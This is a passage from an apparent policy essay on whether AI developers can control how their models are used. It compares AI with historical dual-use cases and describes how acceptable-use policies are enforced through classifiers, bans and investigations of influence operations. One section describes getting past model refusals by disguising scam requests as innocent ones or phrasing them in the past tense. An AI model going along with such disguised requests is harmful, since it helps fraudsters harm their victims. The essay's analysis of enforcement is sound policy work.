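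In cybersecurity, a16z goes further and says that AI creates no new risk overall, because it helps defenders as well as attackers. AI surely helps both, but perhaps not equally. A bank with a good security team will gain more from it than a small hospital that rarely updates its software. If successful attacks on poorly defended organisations rose as models improved, that would be evidence against the firm's position.

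The remaining claim, about costs, requires a comparison that nobody has yet made properly. Casado's stories are about uncertainty, which a clear rule on development might reduce. A rule can also exempt small companies, as California's Senate Bill 1047 would have done with its threshold for training costs. The effect on open-weight models is harder to avoid. The journalist Timothy Lee argued that the bill could have made Meta liable if a criminal removed the safeguards from one of its downloadable models, and that Meta might then have stopped publishing such models. People who value open models count that as a loss. A later article in Tech Policy Press argues that developers should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish its weights.

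If start-ups kept raising money and companies kept publishing weights after such a rule came into force, the claim that it discourages both would look much weaker. The rule's benefits are harder to measure, because we can't count the disasters it prevented.

### When the user is an elected government

Governing use means that the state makes users obey the law, but its meaning is less clear when the state is the user. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with President Trump, thinks the developer should have no say in that case.

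AFPI took up the question when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's product from certain government systems and contracts. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) argues that a company can't build world-changing technology, sell it to the military, present itself as indispensable and then decide when the country may use it. He argues that officials who answer to the public should make decisions about war. After a court in California ruled for Anthropic, Thayer (2026) added in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but may not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". AFPI regards that veto as a danger even if the company never intends sabotage, because a commander can't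 be sure the product will be available when it is needed.

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, which is a serious reason to prefer the president's judgement. That reason applies to every developer, including ones whose restrictions would be foolish or self-serving. But accountable officials also sign contracts, and if they accept a restriction to get a product, it isn't obvious why holding them to it is undemocratic.

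Much also depends on what counts as "lawful". As with the body-camera recordings, the law may permit something only because it used to be impractical. And the government that wants to use the model is often the first to interpret the law, sometimes in secret. People who think existing law has few gaps can accept AFPI's view fairly easily, but those who see many will want another check, which could come from Congress or the courts rather than a company.

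AFPI leaves a developer free to refuse at the start. If its view prevailed, a cautious developer would have to decide on its limits before selling to the military, and perhaps before building anything the military would badly want. AFPI's position therefore gives developers a reason to set limits early, even though it seems to favour building first.

### Regulating the company

In 2025 Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed rules for the largest developers as companies. They think a law on the most advanced AI should apply because of who the developer is, though they don't reject other kinds of rule altogether.

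One argument against model-based triggers is that training computation, the usual measure, is becoming hard to count. Developers use models to generate training data for other models, and it isn't clear whether that computation belongs in the total. Training runs also crash and restart. Some future models may keep learning after release, in which case nearly all their computation might count as training. States could settle these questions differently, and companies would have reason to keep their models just under the threshold. A law could use dangerous abilities as the trigger instead, but then a developer could avoid regulation by not testing for them.

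They object just as strongly to rules on use. Users generally can't detect or correct a tendency to deceive that a model picked up in training. Rules on use can also cover far more than anyone intended. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The duty would have fallen on developers and distributors, and also on companies that only used such a system, unless the Small Business Administration counted them as small. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a business that posts a job advertisement on social media. Because the site's algorithm determines who sees it, the business might have had to assess the algorithm first. There have been similar proposals in at least a dozen states.

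For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest the law could cover companies that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. Legislators can follow company budgets more easily than training methods, and small firms would be exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A widely used AI system likewise depends on its developer's security, monitoring and staff.

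They deliberately leave open what the law would require. It could range from making companies disclose their riskiest activities and any dangerous abilities they found to having inspectors watch them as closely as nuclear power plants. Supporters of building first could accept disclosure, but requiring a licence to train would in effect be an early limit.

Investors at a16z distrust thresholds based on inputs such as training costs because they expect companies to evade them, for instance by outsourcing the training. Guido Appenzeller, a partner, calls such thresholds a "time bomb". Ball and Ramakrishnan had anticipated a similar trick, in which a developer splits its spending among several companies. They argue that courts and regulators already know how to deal with such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that so few firms spend this much that cheating would be obvious. Paying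 a contractor to train a model would presumably still count as spending. Perault prefers a threshold based on a company's impact and market presence. Like spending, these are facts about the company, so the two sides are closer than they sound.

A more serious problem is that a spending threshold could miss some companies with dangerous models. If models well behind the leading ones could help someone make a biological weapon, a law covering only the biggest spenders would miss some of their developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this problem and admit they have no very good answer. Strict controls on owning and using such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which would help no matter who had built the dangerous model.

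### The facts in dispute

Much of the argument over whether to build AI first or set limits early depends on four questions of fact. People can also disagree because they value safety, liberty or economic growth differently.

| Question | What would favour building first | What would favour earlier limits |
|---|---|---|
| Do a developer's terms bind users? | Developers notice serious breaches and can stop them | Developers rarely learn of breaches, or banned users carry on |
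| Do the terms bind states? | Governments keep to restrictions they have accepted | Governments override or replace developers that refuse |
| How fast do substitutes arrive? | Rivals need years to match a dangerous ability | Rivals need months |
| Which rules get enforced? | Authorities punish misuse quickly enough to change conduct | Authorities can make developers meet conditions before training or release, but act on misuse too late |

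The answers won't matter equally to everyone. Perault's argument can hold even if terms of use are weak, because it relies on prosecutors rather than developers. AFPI would welcome a finding that terms don't bind an elected government.

If substitutes appeared quickly, developers would have less control over their customers later, and one developer's decision not to build something would delay it by only a few months. Supporters of early limits would then need rules that bound every serious competitor, and supporters of building first would need to enforce the law against users who could switch to another model whenever a developer cut them off.

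## What older dual-use technologies show

Makers of other dual-use technologies, which serve both harmless and harmful ends or both civilian and military ones, have also faced buyers who could go elsewhere and governments that would accept no conditions. Their experience gives some idea of how long a maker's say lasts. The atomic bomb, a Canadian reactor in India, encryption software, execution drugs and the Starlink satellite network are not a random sample, but they are worth comparing because the makers' control over use differed in each case. The bomb's scientists could only give advice. Canada had a promise from India, and the programmer who gave away his encryption software had no control over its use. Drug companies could refuse the next order, and SpaceX could switch off a service while people were using it.

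All five cases became well known because of a dispute over use. Makers whose limits worked without dispute get less attention, so these cases can show how control fails or survives, but not how often each happens.

### The atomic bomb

Many of the scientists on the Manhattan Project, the US wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of them tried to limit how their own government would use the bomb. On June 11 a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, finished a secret report.

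*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed showing the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island before deciding whether to use it against Japan. Its main concern was an arms race. It argued that secrecy could protect the United States for no more than "a few years", because scientists in Britain, France and the Soviet Union already knew the basic physics and uranium was too widespread for one side to buy up. It suggested that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with help from spies inside the project.

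The committee also described two ways to control the bomb internationally. Inspectors could ration uranium ore so strictly that no country could make enough explosive, though that would also rule out nuclear power. Or countries could produce as much as they liked while inspectors accounted for every pound of uranium mined. A signed agreement without such controls would not be enough, because no nation could stake its existence on trusting another to keep its word.

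According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, senior officials had already rejected a demonstration on May 31 because the bomb might fail to explode, and because Japan might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area. They also accepted that the American monopoly would not last. Industrialists on the project put the lead over the Soviet Union at three to ten years. Both sides therefore expected another country to build the bomb, but they disagreed about what to do until then.

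The officials asked four leading scientists for advice: Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), the four saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had "no proprietary rights" over such decisions and no special competence in political or military problems.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee who had helped start the project, then tried to reach the president. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 colleagues signed it on July 17, the day after the first test explosion. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb*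 (2016), General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as secret, and neither the secretary nor Truman saw it.

The scientists lost an argument but none of the four powers, which they had never had. The army owned the bombs. The scientists' only real influence came from their labour, and it was greatest before the bomb worked. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and the project carried on without him. To stop it, many scientists would have had to leave together while most of them still thought they were racing Germany.

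Britain's veto over American use of the atomic bomb is a clear case of erosion. Under the *Quebec Agreement* of August 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use the bomb against anyone else "without each other's consent". Britain gave its consent in July 1945. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by the State Department official Arneson, describes what happened to the partnership once the bomb worked. The United States declined to share designs for plutonium plants, and in 1946 Congress restricted the sharing of atomic information by law. In January 1948 a new arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended the British veto. Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, and the United States got most of the available uranium ore. The Americans had wanted British help to finish the bomb quickly, but by 1948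 they could make more bombs without it.

### The CIRUS reactor

A reactor that runs on natural uranium produces plutonium in its fuel rods. A country that can separate the plutonium chemically can make a bomb with it, so the same reactor can serve both research and weapons.

In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a nuclear reactor, later called CIRUS, as foreign aid. *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), a summary of the agreement, describes how Canada would pay for design, manufacture and training while India provided the site and labour. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes only. The United States supplied the heavy water that the reactor needed to sustain its reaction, in return for a similar promise.

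Canada had not secured a right to inspect, and when it tried to add one later it got very little. *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960), a secret American record, describes the terms a Canadian diplomat showed a US official. India's atomic energy commission would keep the records and inspect itself. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but only of plutonium from Canadian fuel rods. The reactor would burn Indian rods too, and according to the terms themselves, nobody could tell which rods the plutonium had come from. The US official replied that, in his view, Canada had no safeguards at all.

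The diplomat explained that Canada could hardly insist in 1960 on something it had left out in 1956. India might also have finished the reactor alone, using only its own fuel, and Canada feared that the reactor would then fail and embarrass its designers. So India could do without Canada before the reactor had started, and Canada had too much prestige at stake to withdraw.

CIRUS started up in July 1960. About ten years later, India stopped releasing figures on its plutonium production, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). Pierre Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, responded by warning India directly not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. But the head of Canada's atomic energy agency visited India and came away believing there was "no chance" of a test while Indira Gandhi was prime minister and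 her atomic energy chief kept his job. On May 18, 1974, while both were still in office, India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS.

Whether India broke its promise depends on what "peaceful" meant. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) says that India cheated, and notes that India now admits it was testing a weapon design. At the time, India called the test a peaceful explosion, of the kind engineers hoped to use for digging and mining. The United States had told India in 1970 that it did not count such explosions as peaceful use. But in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable sent on the day of the test, Schneider (1974) found nothing deceptive in India's public statements and acknowledged that India had never accepted the American reading. Canada had relied on a term that it could not check and that India understood differently.

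Canada could still stop supplying fuel and equipment, and it did. It suspended nuclear cooperation at once and, as Martin notes, formally ended it in May 1976 after talks on stricter inspection failed. The Soviet Union supplied India instead. CIRUS ran until 2010, 36 years after the test, when India closed it under a nuclear deal with the United States, as the Deccan Herald reported.

The test did change the terms for later buyers. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1975 they agreed on a list of items that a country could buy only if it accepted checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency. These checks include inspections, remote monitoring and seals, according to the Arms Control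 Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. Suppliers now set the condition before delivery, and because the main exporters all required the same checks, a buyer who disliked the terms could not simply go to another supplier.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules had large gaps. They were voluntary, and the members kept them weak enough to be acceptable to France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group stopped meeting in 1978 and started again only after the Gulf War exposed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme. It then required buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, but later made an exception for India. An American official who helped found the group wrote that its rules closed many loopholes but could not prevent a country from developing weapons on its own.

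This history gives some support to setting limits early, since conditions of sale did more than Canada's later warnings. But the suppliers agreed to those conditions only after a promise had publicly failed. Before 1974, competition for reactor sales gave each supplier a reason to ask less of buyers.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required the same kind of licence as exporting a weapon. Companies could sell encryption abroad fairly easily only if the keys were short, usually 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles that number, so the 128-bit keys that Americans could buy at home had 2^88 times as many. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit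 key in three and a half hours by using about 250 computers to try possible keys.

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, did not want any limit on who could use strong encryption. In June 1991 he released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for protecting email. He hurried to release it before the Senate could pass a bill that would have pressed companies to build in access for the police. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators examined for about three years whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, and prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction could not have recalled the copies already in circulation. MIT Press had also published the program's source code as a book, and the export rules did not cover books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of a newer version and turned it back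 into working software.

Daniel Bernstein, also a Berkeley graduate student, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He argued that computer code is speech protected by the First Amendment. A district court agreed, and in May 1999 a federal appeals panel did too, by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before they did. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on appeal, although people often cite it as the one that ended the controls. It therefore leaves open whether a government could require a licence to publish model weights.

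Under the new rules of January 2000, companies could export strong encryption to most countries after a single review, and anyone could put source code online after notifying the government. Commercial pressure probably contributed as much to the change as the courts did. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The controls could no longer keep foreigners from getting strong encryption, but they could still stop American firms from selling it to them.

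For several years, the export controls led the largest American software companies to ship versions abroad with weakened encryption. This mattered because most people use whatever software comes with their computer. Licensing worked on companies that had a business to lose, but not on people who gave their code away. The weak versions also caused harm long after the policy ended. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, because nobody had removed them from the software.

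In 2026 the US government stepped in earlier, while the research was still going on. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency, about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did.

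In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat and did not announce a pause. Newer "post-quantum" standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies were restricting access to the research. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they will not publish their methods. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

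In an essay that week, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research. She favours careful disclosure, but thinks no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement supports this, since two competitors found weaknesses independently within months of each other.

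A pause could still be useful if it lasted only until banks, hospitals and governments had replaced the vulnerable encryption. After that, knowing the weaknesses would help an attacker much less, though it would still help someone who had kept recordings of old messages. But many hospitals will take far longer to change their systems than Anthropic and OpenAI, which are unusually well equipped to do so quickly. A rival laboratory may find the same weaknesses before those hospitals finish.

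### Execution drugs

American states usually carry out executions with drugs that hospitals also need. In January 2011 the only American maker of thiopental, the anaesthetic most states used, stopped producing it. Many states switched to pentobarbital. The Danish company Lundbeck sold the injectable form in the United States, where doctors used it for emergencies such as severe epileptic seizures.

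Lundbeck objected to the new use but did not want to take the drug away from patients. In July 2011 it stopped selling through ordinary wholesalers and began supplying the drug through a single pharmacy service that shipped directly to buyers. Lundbeck reviewed each order and turned away prisons in states that carried out executions. Buyers had to sign a promise not to pass the drug on without permission. Lundbeck could now see and stop sales, which it could not do when the states first began using its drug. At the end of the year it sold the product to another company, Akorn, which agreed to keep the restrictions.

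Pfizer introduced similar controls on seven drugs in May 2016, after buying a company that made several of them. More than 20 other manufacturers already had some restrictions. Pfizer's decision ended the last open supply of execution drugs from manufacturers approved by US regulators.

The controls considerably reduced the supply of manufactured drugs, because drugs expire and prisons cannot rely on old stock for long. Texas ran out of usable manufactured pentobarbital in September 2013. Executions nationwide fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016. Nobody can say how much of that fall the companies caused, because courts had also delayed many executions and juries were imposing fewer death sentences.

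Some states still obtained drugs for executions despite such restrictions. In 2017 the distributor McKesson said that Arkansas had bought a Pfizer drug from it without revealing the purpose, and had then kept the drug after getting a refund. A judge ordered the state not to use it, but the state's supreme court lifted the order a day later and the executions went ahead. The manufacturer Alvogen had more success in Nevada in 2018. Hours before a planned execution, a judge barred the state from using the company's sedative, and the state never carried out that execution.

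The states found substitutes for most of what they lost. Texas and Missouri bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order. Many states passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret, so manufacturers could no longer see where the drugs came from. Several states tried midazolam, a sedative, and some of those executions went terribly wrong. Joseph Wood took nearly two hours to die in Arizona in 2014. Alabama executed a prisoner with nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in March 2025. The United States executed more than 40 people in 2025, about as many as in the year Lundbeck began its controls.

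The controls mostly worked if the drug companies wanted to keep their own products out of executions, which is a reasonable goal. They were less effective at preventing executions. They caused delays, but they also pushed some states towards methods that may have been worse for the prisoners. An AI developer that forbids a use faces the same distinction between refusing to take part and preventing the use altogether.

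### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, headed by Elon Musk, runs Starlink, a network of thousands of satellites that provides internet access through small dishes called terminals. It switched on the service in Ukraine in February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, and the Ukrainian army soon depended on it. SpaceX controls the satellites and the software on every terminal, so it can cut off one customer, one terminal or a whole area, or change what the terminals do by sending them an update.

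SpaceX used some of this power to restrict Ukraine's military use of Starlink. In September 2022 Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet with sea drones, and Musk refused. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had switched off the service during the attack, but he later corrected this because SpaceX had not been providing coverage there. In 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit the use of Starlink for controlling drones.

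Stopping the Russian army from using Starlink was harder. In February 2024 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that Russian troops were using it in occupied territory. SpaceX said it did not sell to Russia, and the terminals appeared to have come through middlemen in other countries. The company knew where each terminal was but not who had it. Ukrainian and Russian soldiers were using identical dishes a few kilometres apart, along a front line that kept moving. If SpaceX had switched off service in a contested strip, it would have cut off Ukrainian soldiers as well.

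A Pentagon official said in May 2024 that the US government had worked with SpaceX and Ukraine to counter Russia's use of Starlink terminals, but the use continued. By January 2026 Russian forces were fitting terminals to attack drones so that operators could steer them over long distances. SpaceX first restricted fast-moving terminals. In February, SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry limited service in Ukraine to terminals on an approved list. Ukrainian officials soon reported that Russian units along the front had lost their connections. They also warned that Russia was pressing Ukrainians, including the families of prisoners of war, to register terminals on its behalf.

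SpaceX could switch off any terminal from the start, but it could not tell the two armies apart until the Ukrainian government helped by registering its own users. The fix came two years after the first public reports, and it inconvenienced Ukrainians who had not registered in time. Still, SpaceX's say over Russian use grew between 2024 and 2026 rather than eroding. Russia's lack of a comparable network to switch to also mattered.

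### Comparing the cases with AI models

| Case | Set terms | See use | Stop use | Change the product | Could users do without the maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (the scientists) | No, they could only give advice | Only what the army told them | No | No, once the army had the bombs | Yes, the state owned the bombs |
| CIRUS (Canada) | Yes, but India read the promise differently | Very little, as India inspected itself | Fuel and equipment only, not the reactor | No | Yes, with Indian fuel and Soviet supplies |
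| Encryption (Zimmermann) | He sought no limit; the state's export rules failed to hold the program back | No | No | New versions only; old copies still worked | Yes, anyone could copy the program |
| Execution drugs (Lundbeck, Pfizer) | Yes, through contracts with distributors | Orders, but not what states bought in secret | New sales, with some leaks | Not without affecting patients | Yes, though often with worse substitutes |
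| Starlink (SpaceX) | Yes | Location, but not who held a terminal until 2026 | Yes, at once | Yes, by software update | Not easily |

The developer or host of a hosted model has much the same technical control as SpaceX, and the same trouble telling users apart, since a criminal with a stolen account may send the same requests as a security tester. One remedy, as with the Ukrainian list, is to verify people before giving them access to the most dangerous abilities. But the leading AI models have several close rivals, which Starlink did not.

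Where good rival models exist, the execution drugs are a better guide. A user of a hosted model can't stockpile answers to questions that haven't come up yet, so losing access takes effect faster than it did for a prison with drugs in stock. But switching to another model can take an afternoon, whereas a state that changed its method of execution often needed new laws and years of litigation. A weaker model may also be good enough. The states accepted drugs that worked badly because their aim was to carry out the sentence, and someone planning a fraud may be just as willing to accept clumsier emails.

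CIRUS resembles a model whose weights a customer holds on its own computers, as in Aleph Alpha's case. The developer can withhold updates, much as Canada withheld fuel, but the customer can keep running what it has. A developer that wants to inspect the customer's records should secure the right to do so in the contract before it hands over the weights. This is easier if its competitors ask for the same right, because otherwise the customer can buy from a competitor that asks for less.

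Open-weight models are closest to PGP, since the developer can't recall a copy or tell who is running it. But PGP ran on a home computer, while the largest models need many expensive chips, so export controls on chips could limit some users whom controls on copying wouldn't reach. This difference from PGP matters less for smaller models, and it shrinks as those models improve.

The bomb is the nearest precedent for a model that a government builds or takes over. People who work at AI companies are also in a similar position to the Chicago scientists. They may care a great deal about how others use a model, but they do not own it, and they have the most influence while their employer still needs them to build it. They can leave more easily than physicists could in wartime, and if a large group left together, the company might lose its lead, though some would probably join a competitor building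 the same thing. Their influence will also decline as AI systems do more of the research.

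## How acceptable-use policies work on hosted models

A developer that hosts its own model can cut off a user in seconds, but it first has to find out which users are breaking its acceptable-use policy.

### From written policy to ban

Suppose Heron's developer also sells access directly to the public. A fraudster opens an account to write fake police emails demanding payment of a made-up fine.

A hosted model's acceptable-use policy already forbids fraud. All 30 policies that Klyman studied banned illegal content. By opening an account, a fraudster agrees that the developer may restrict or ban them.

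The model's training is the first safeguard that might stop the fraudster. Developers remove some forbidden material from the text a model learns from, then train the model to refuse forbidden requests. In a common method, people compare the model's answers, and developers train it further to give the kind they prefer, including refusals. Too much of this training makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Anthropic measured how often Claude 3 did that.

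A crude request for a scam will probably fail. But a fraudster can instead ask for a polite reminder about an unpaid fine, which a real police force might send. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) points out that a phishing email, which tricks people into handing over money or passwords, can look identical to an innocent one. It also cites researchers who got past refusals by putting the request in the past tense.

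Separate software screens what users send and what the model sends back. The simplest kind compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with a list of known illegal images. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse and exploitation to the American clearing house for such reports, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Fingerprint matching produced 12,614 of them. A classifier, a model trained to recognise a type of content, produced another 2,018 for material that was not on the list.

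Developers have no list of known fraudulent emails to match against, so they depend on classifiers. Even a good classifier raises many false alarms. If one request in 10,000 is fraudulent, a million requests include 100 fraudulent ones. A classifier that catches 99 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will flag 99 fraudulent requests and 9,999 innocent ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, so a developer that banned everyone it flagged would lose many honest customers.

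Developers look at the account as well as the request. They can check where a user connects from and whether several accounts send nearly identical requests. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes using reports from users alongside automatic detection. Some signals are breaches in themselves. For example, Anthropic may ban an account created in a country it doesn't serve, without having to prove what the account was for.

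Human investigators take on the harder cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-written social media posts led to the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The people promoting it wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, hid their location with VPNs and told the model to remove any sign in their English that they were Russian. A language student might make that last request too, but it looks more suspicious coming from someone who posts political comments on behalf of an institute.

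The investigators then sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One page called Germany's former government, which Germans call the traffic-light coalition, the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so the name is a sign of machine translation. OpenAI's automatic screening could not have caught any of this because the articles did not come from OpenAI's models.

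Once the developer decides an account has broken the rules, it can warn the user, suspend the account or close it. A banned user can appeal, or open another account with a new email address. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) uses the label "recidivist" for STORM-2035, an Iranian influence operation whose accounts the company had banned in August 2024. OpenAI also found an apparent influence-for-hire group doing the same kind of work the company had reported a year earlier.

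Some banned users move to a different developer. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links people whose activity OpenAI had disrupted the year before to a campaign that Anthropic had exposed. OpenAI could make the connection only because Anthropic had published the details. A ban therefore takes a determined user some time and effort to get around, and it takes more when developers share what they find.

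### What resale and privacy settings hide

When a cloud company hosts the model, most of this work falls to the host. Anthropic, for instance, says it uses its image matching and classifiers on its "first-party services", which it runs itself. But the host may not see much either. The firm whose police-report software uses Heron may send every force's requests through a single account at the cloud company. If one officer misuses the tool, the host sees a few odd requests from a busy customer, and Heron's developer may see nothing.

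The host also has to know which rules to apply. Klyman compared policies by counting how often two developers either both listed a prohibition or both left it out. Anthropic's policy agreed less than 60 percent of the time with that of each of the six other developers whose models AWS offered. To enforce them all, AWS would have had to apply several quite different sets of rules, and Klyman found little evidence that hosts had built the tools for this. Since 2024, AWS has taken on human review for some Claude models.

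Privacy settings also make misuse harder to investigate. Some business customers arrange for the developer or host to keep no record of a request once the model has answered it. Filters can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators can't go back through the account's history, the kind of record where OpenAI found its evidence about the Burke Institute. A hospital has good reasons to want this setting, but someone planning misuse would want it too, so providers have to decide whether to trust a customer before they can assess how it uses the model.

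### What developers disclose

Klyman's study describes 30 policies as they stood in April 2024, and many have changed since. Together they prohibited 127 kinds of use. Anthropic's policy listed 69, OpenAI's and Cohere's 46 each, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi only 6. A longer list isn't necessarily stricter. Only 21 policies mentioned harm to children or child sexual abuse material, but all 30 covered the latter by banning illegal content. More policies (26) mentioned disinformation, and Klyman took this as a sign that some companies respond more to political and reputational risk than to the likely harm.

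Few of the developers disclosed how they enforced these policies. Several explained more later in 2024, when they sent information to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in the next edition, with OpenAI losing 14 points and Meta 29. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the index had changed its questions and added new companies, but some companies had also stopped publishing things they used to. The use and effects of models after release were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

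Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, first in *Platform Security* (2025) and then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and later editions of that page.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

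The last figure is almost eight times the one before it. Claude may have attracted more users, more of them may have misused it, or Anthropic may have become better at catching them. A rival that opened thousands of fake accounts to copy the model would also raise the total. The count may also include more kinds of violation. Until August 2025 the page referred only to breaches of the usage policy, but later versions add other terms of service and the rule on supported countries, so the total can now include a student whose only violation is using Claude for homework in an unsupported country.

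Anthropic also overturned more bans, reversing 42,000 in the first half of 2026, or about 11 percent of the number appealed. In the previous half-year, according to Anthropic, it overturned 1,700, or about 3 percent. Either innocent people made up a bigger share of those banned in the larger crackdown, or the reviewers became more lenient.

### Two campaigns in October 2026

OpenAI's reports on misuse describe a small number of operations in detail. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has eight case studies, mostly of scams and covert influence campaigns. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June) covers two groups of accounts that probably came from China. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8) covers one campaign from Russia and one from Iran.

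OpenAI called the Russian campaign "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented person. The operators seem to have used her to run the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The centre employed local people who did real research and apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

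Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and also seem to have tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. They also impersonated government officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

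The operators mostly used ChatGPT for office work, chiefly writing reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see them make campaign material with its models. But the reports helped expose campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators had an obvious reason to exaggerate their success to a boss, though the official denials suggest that they had some success.

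OpenAI put the campaign in Category 5 of a six-category scale, devised at the Brookings Institution, for how far an influence operation spreads. It was the first operation at that level that OpenAI had disrupted. The Burke Institute had been at the lower end of Category 3.

The Iranian campaign, "Bogus Bylines", offered publications articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under the names of seven fake journalists. About a dozen publications ran or reprinted nearly 100 of them. Most were small or medium-sized, but one had almost two million followers on Facebook. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write to editors and report on their own work. They also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone seems to have noticed.

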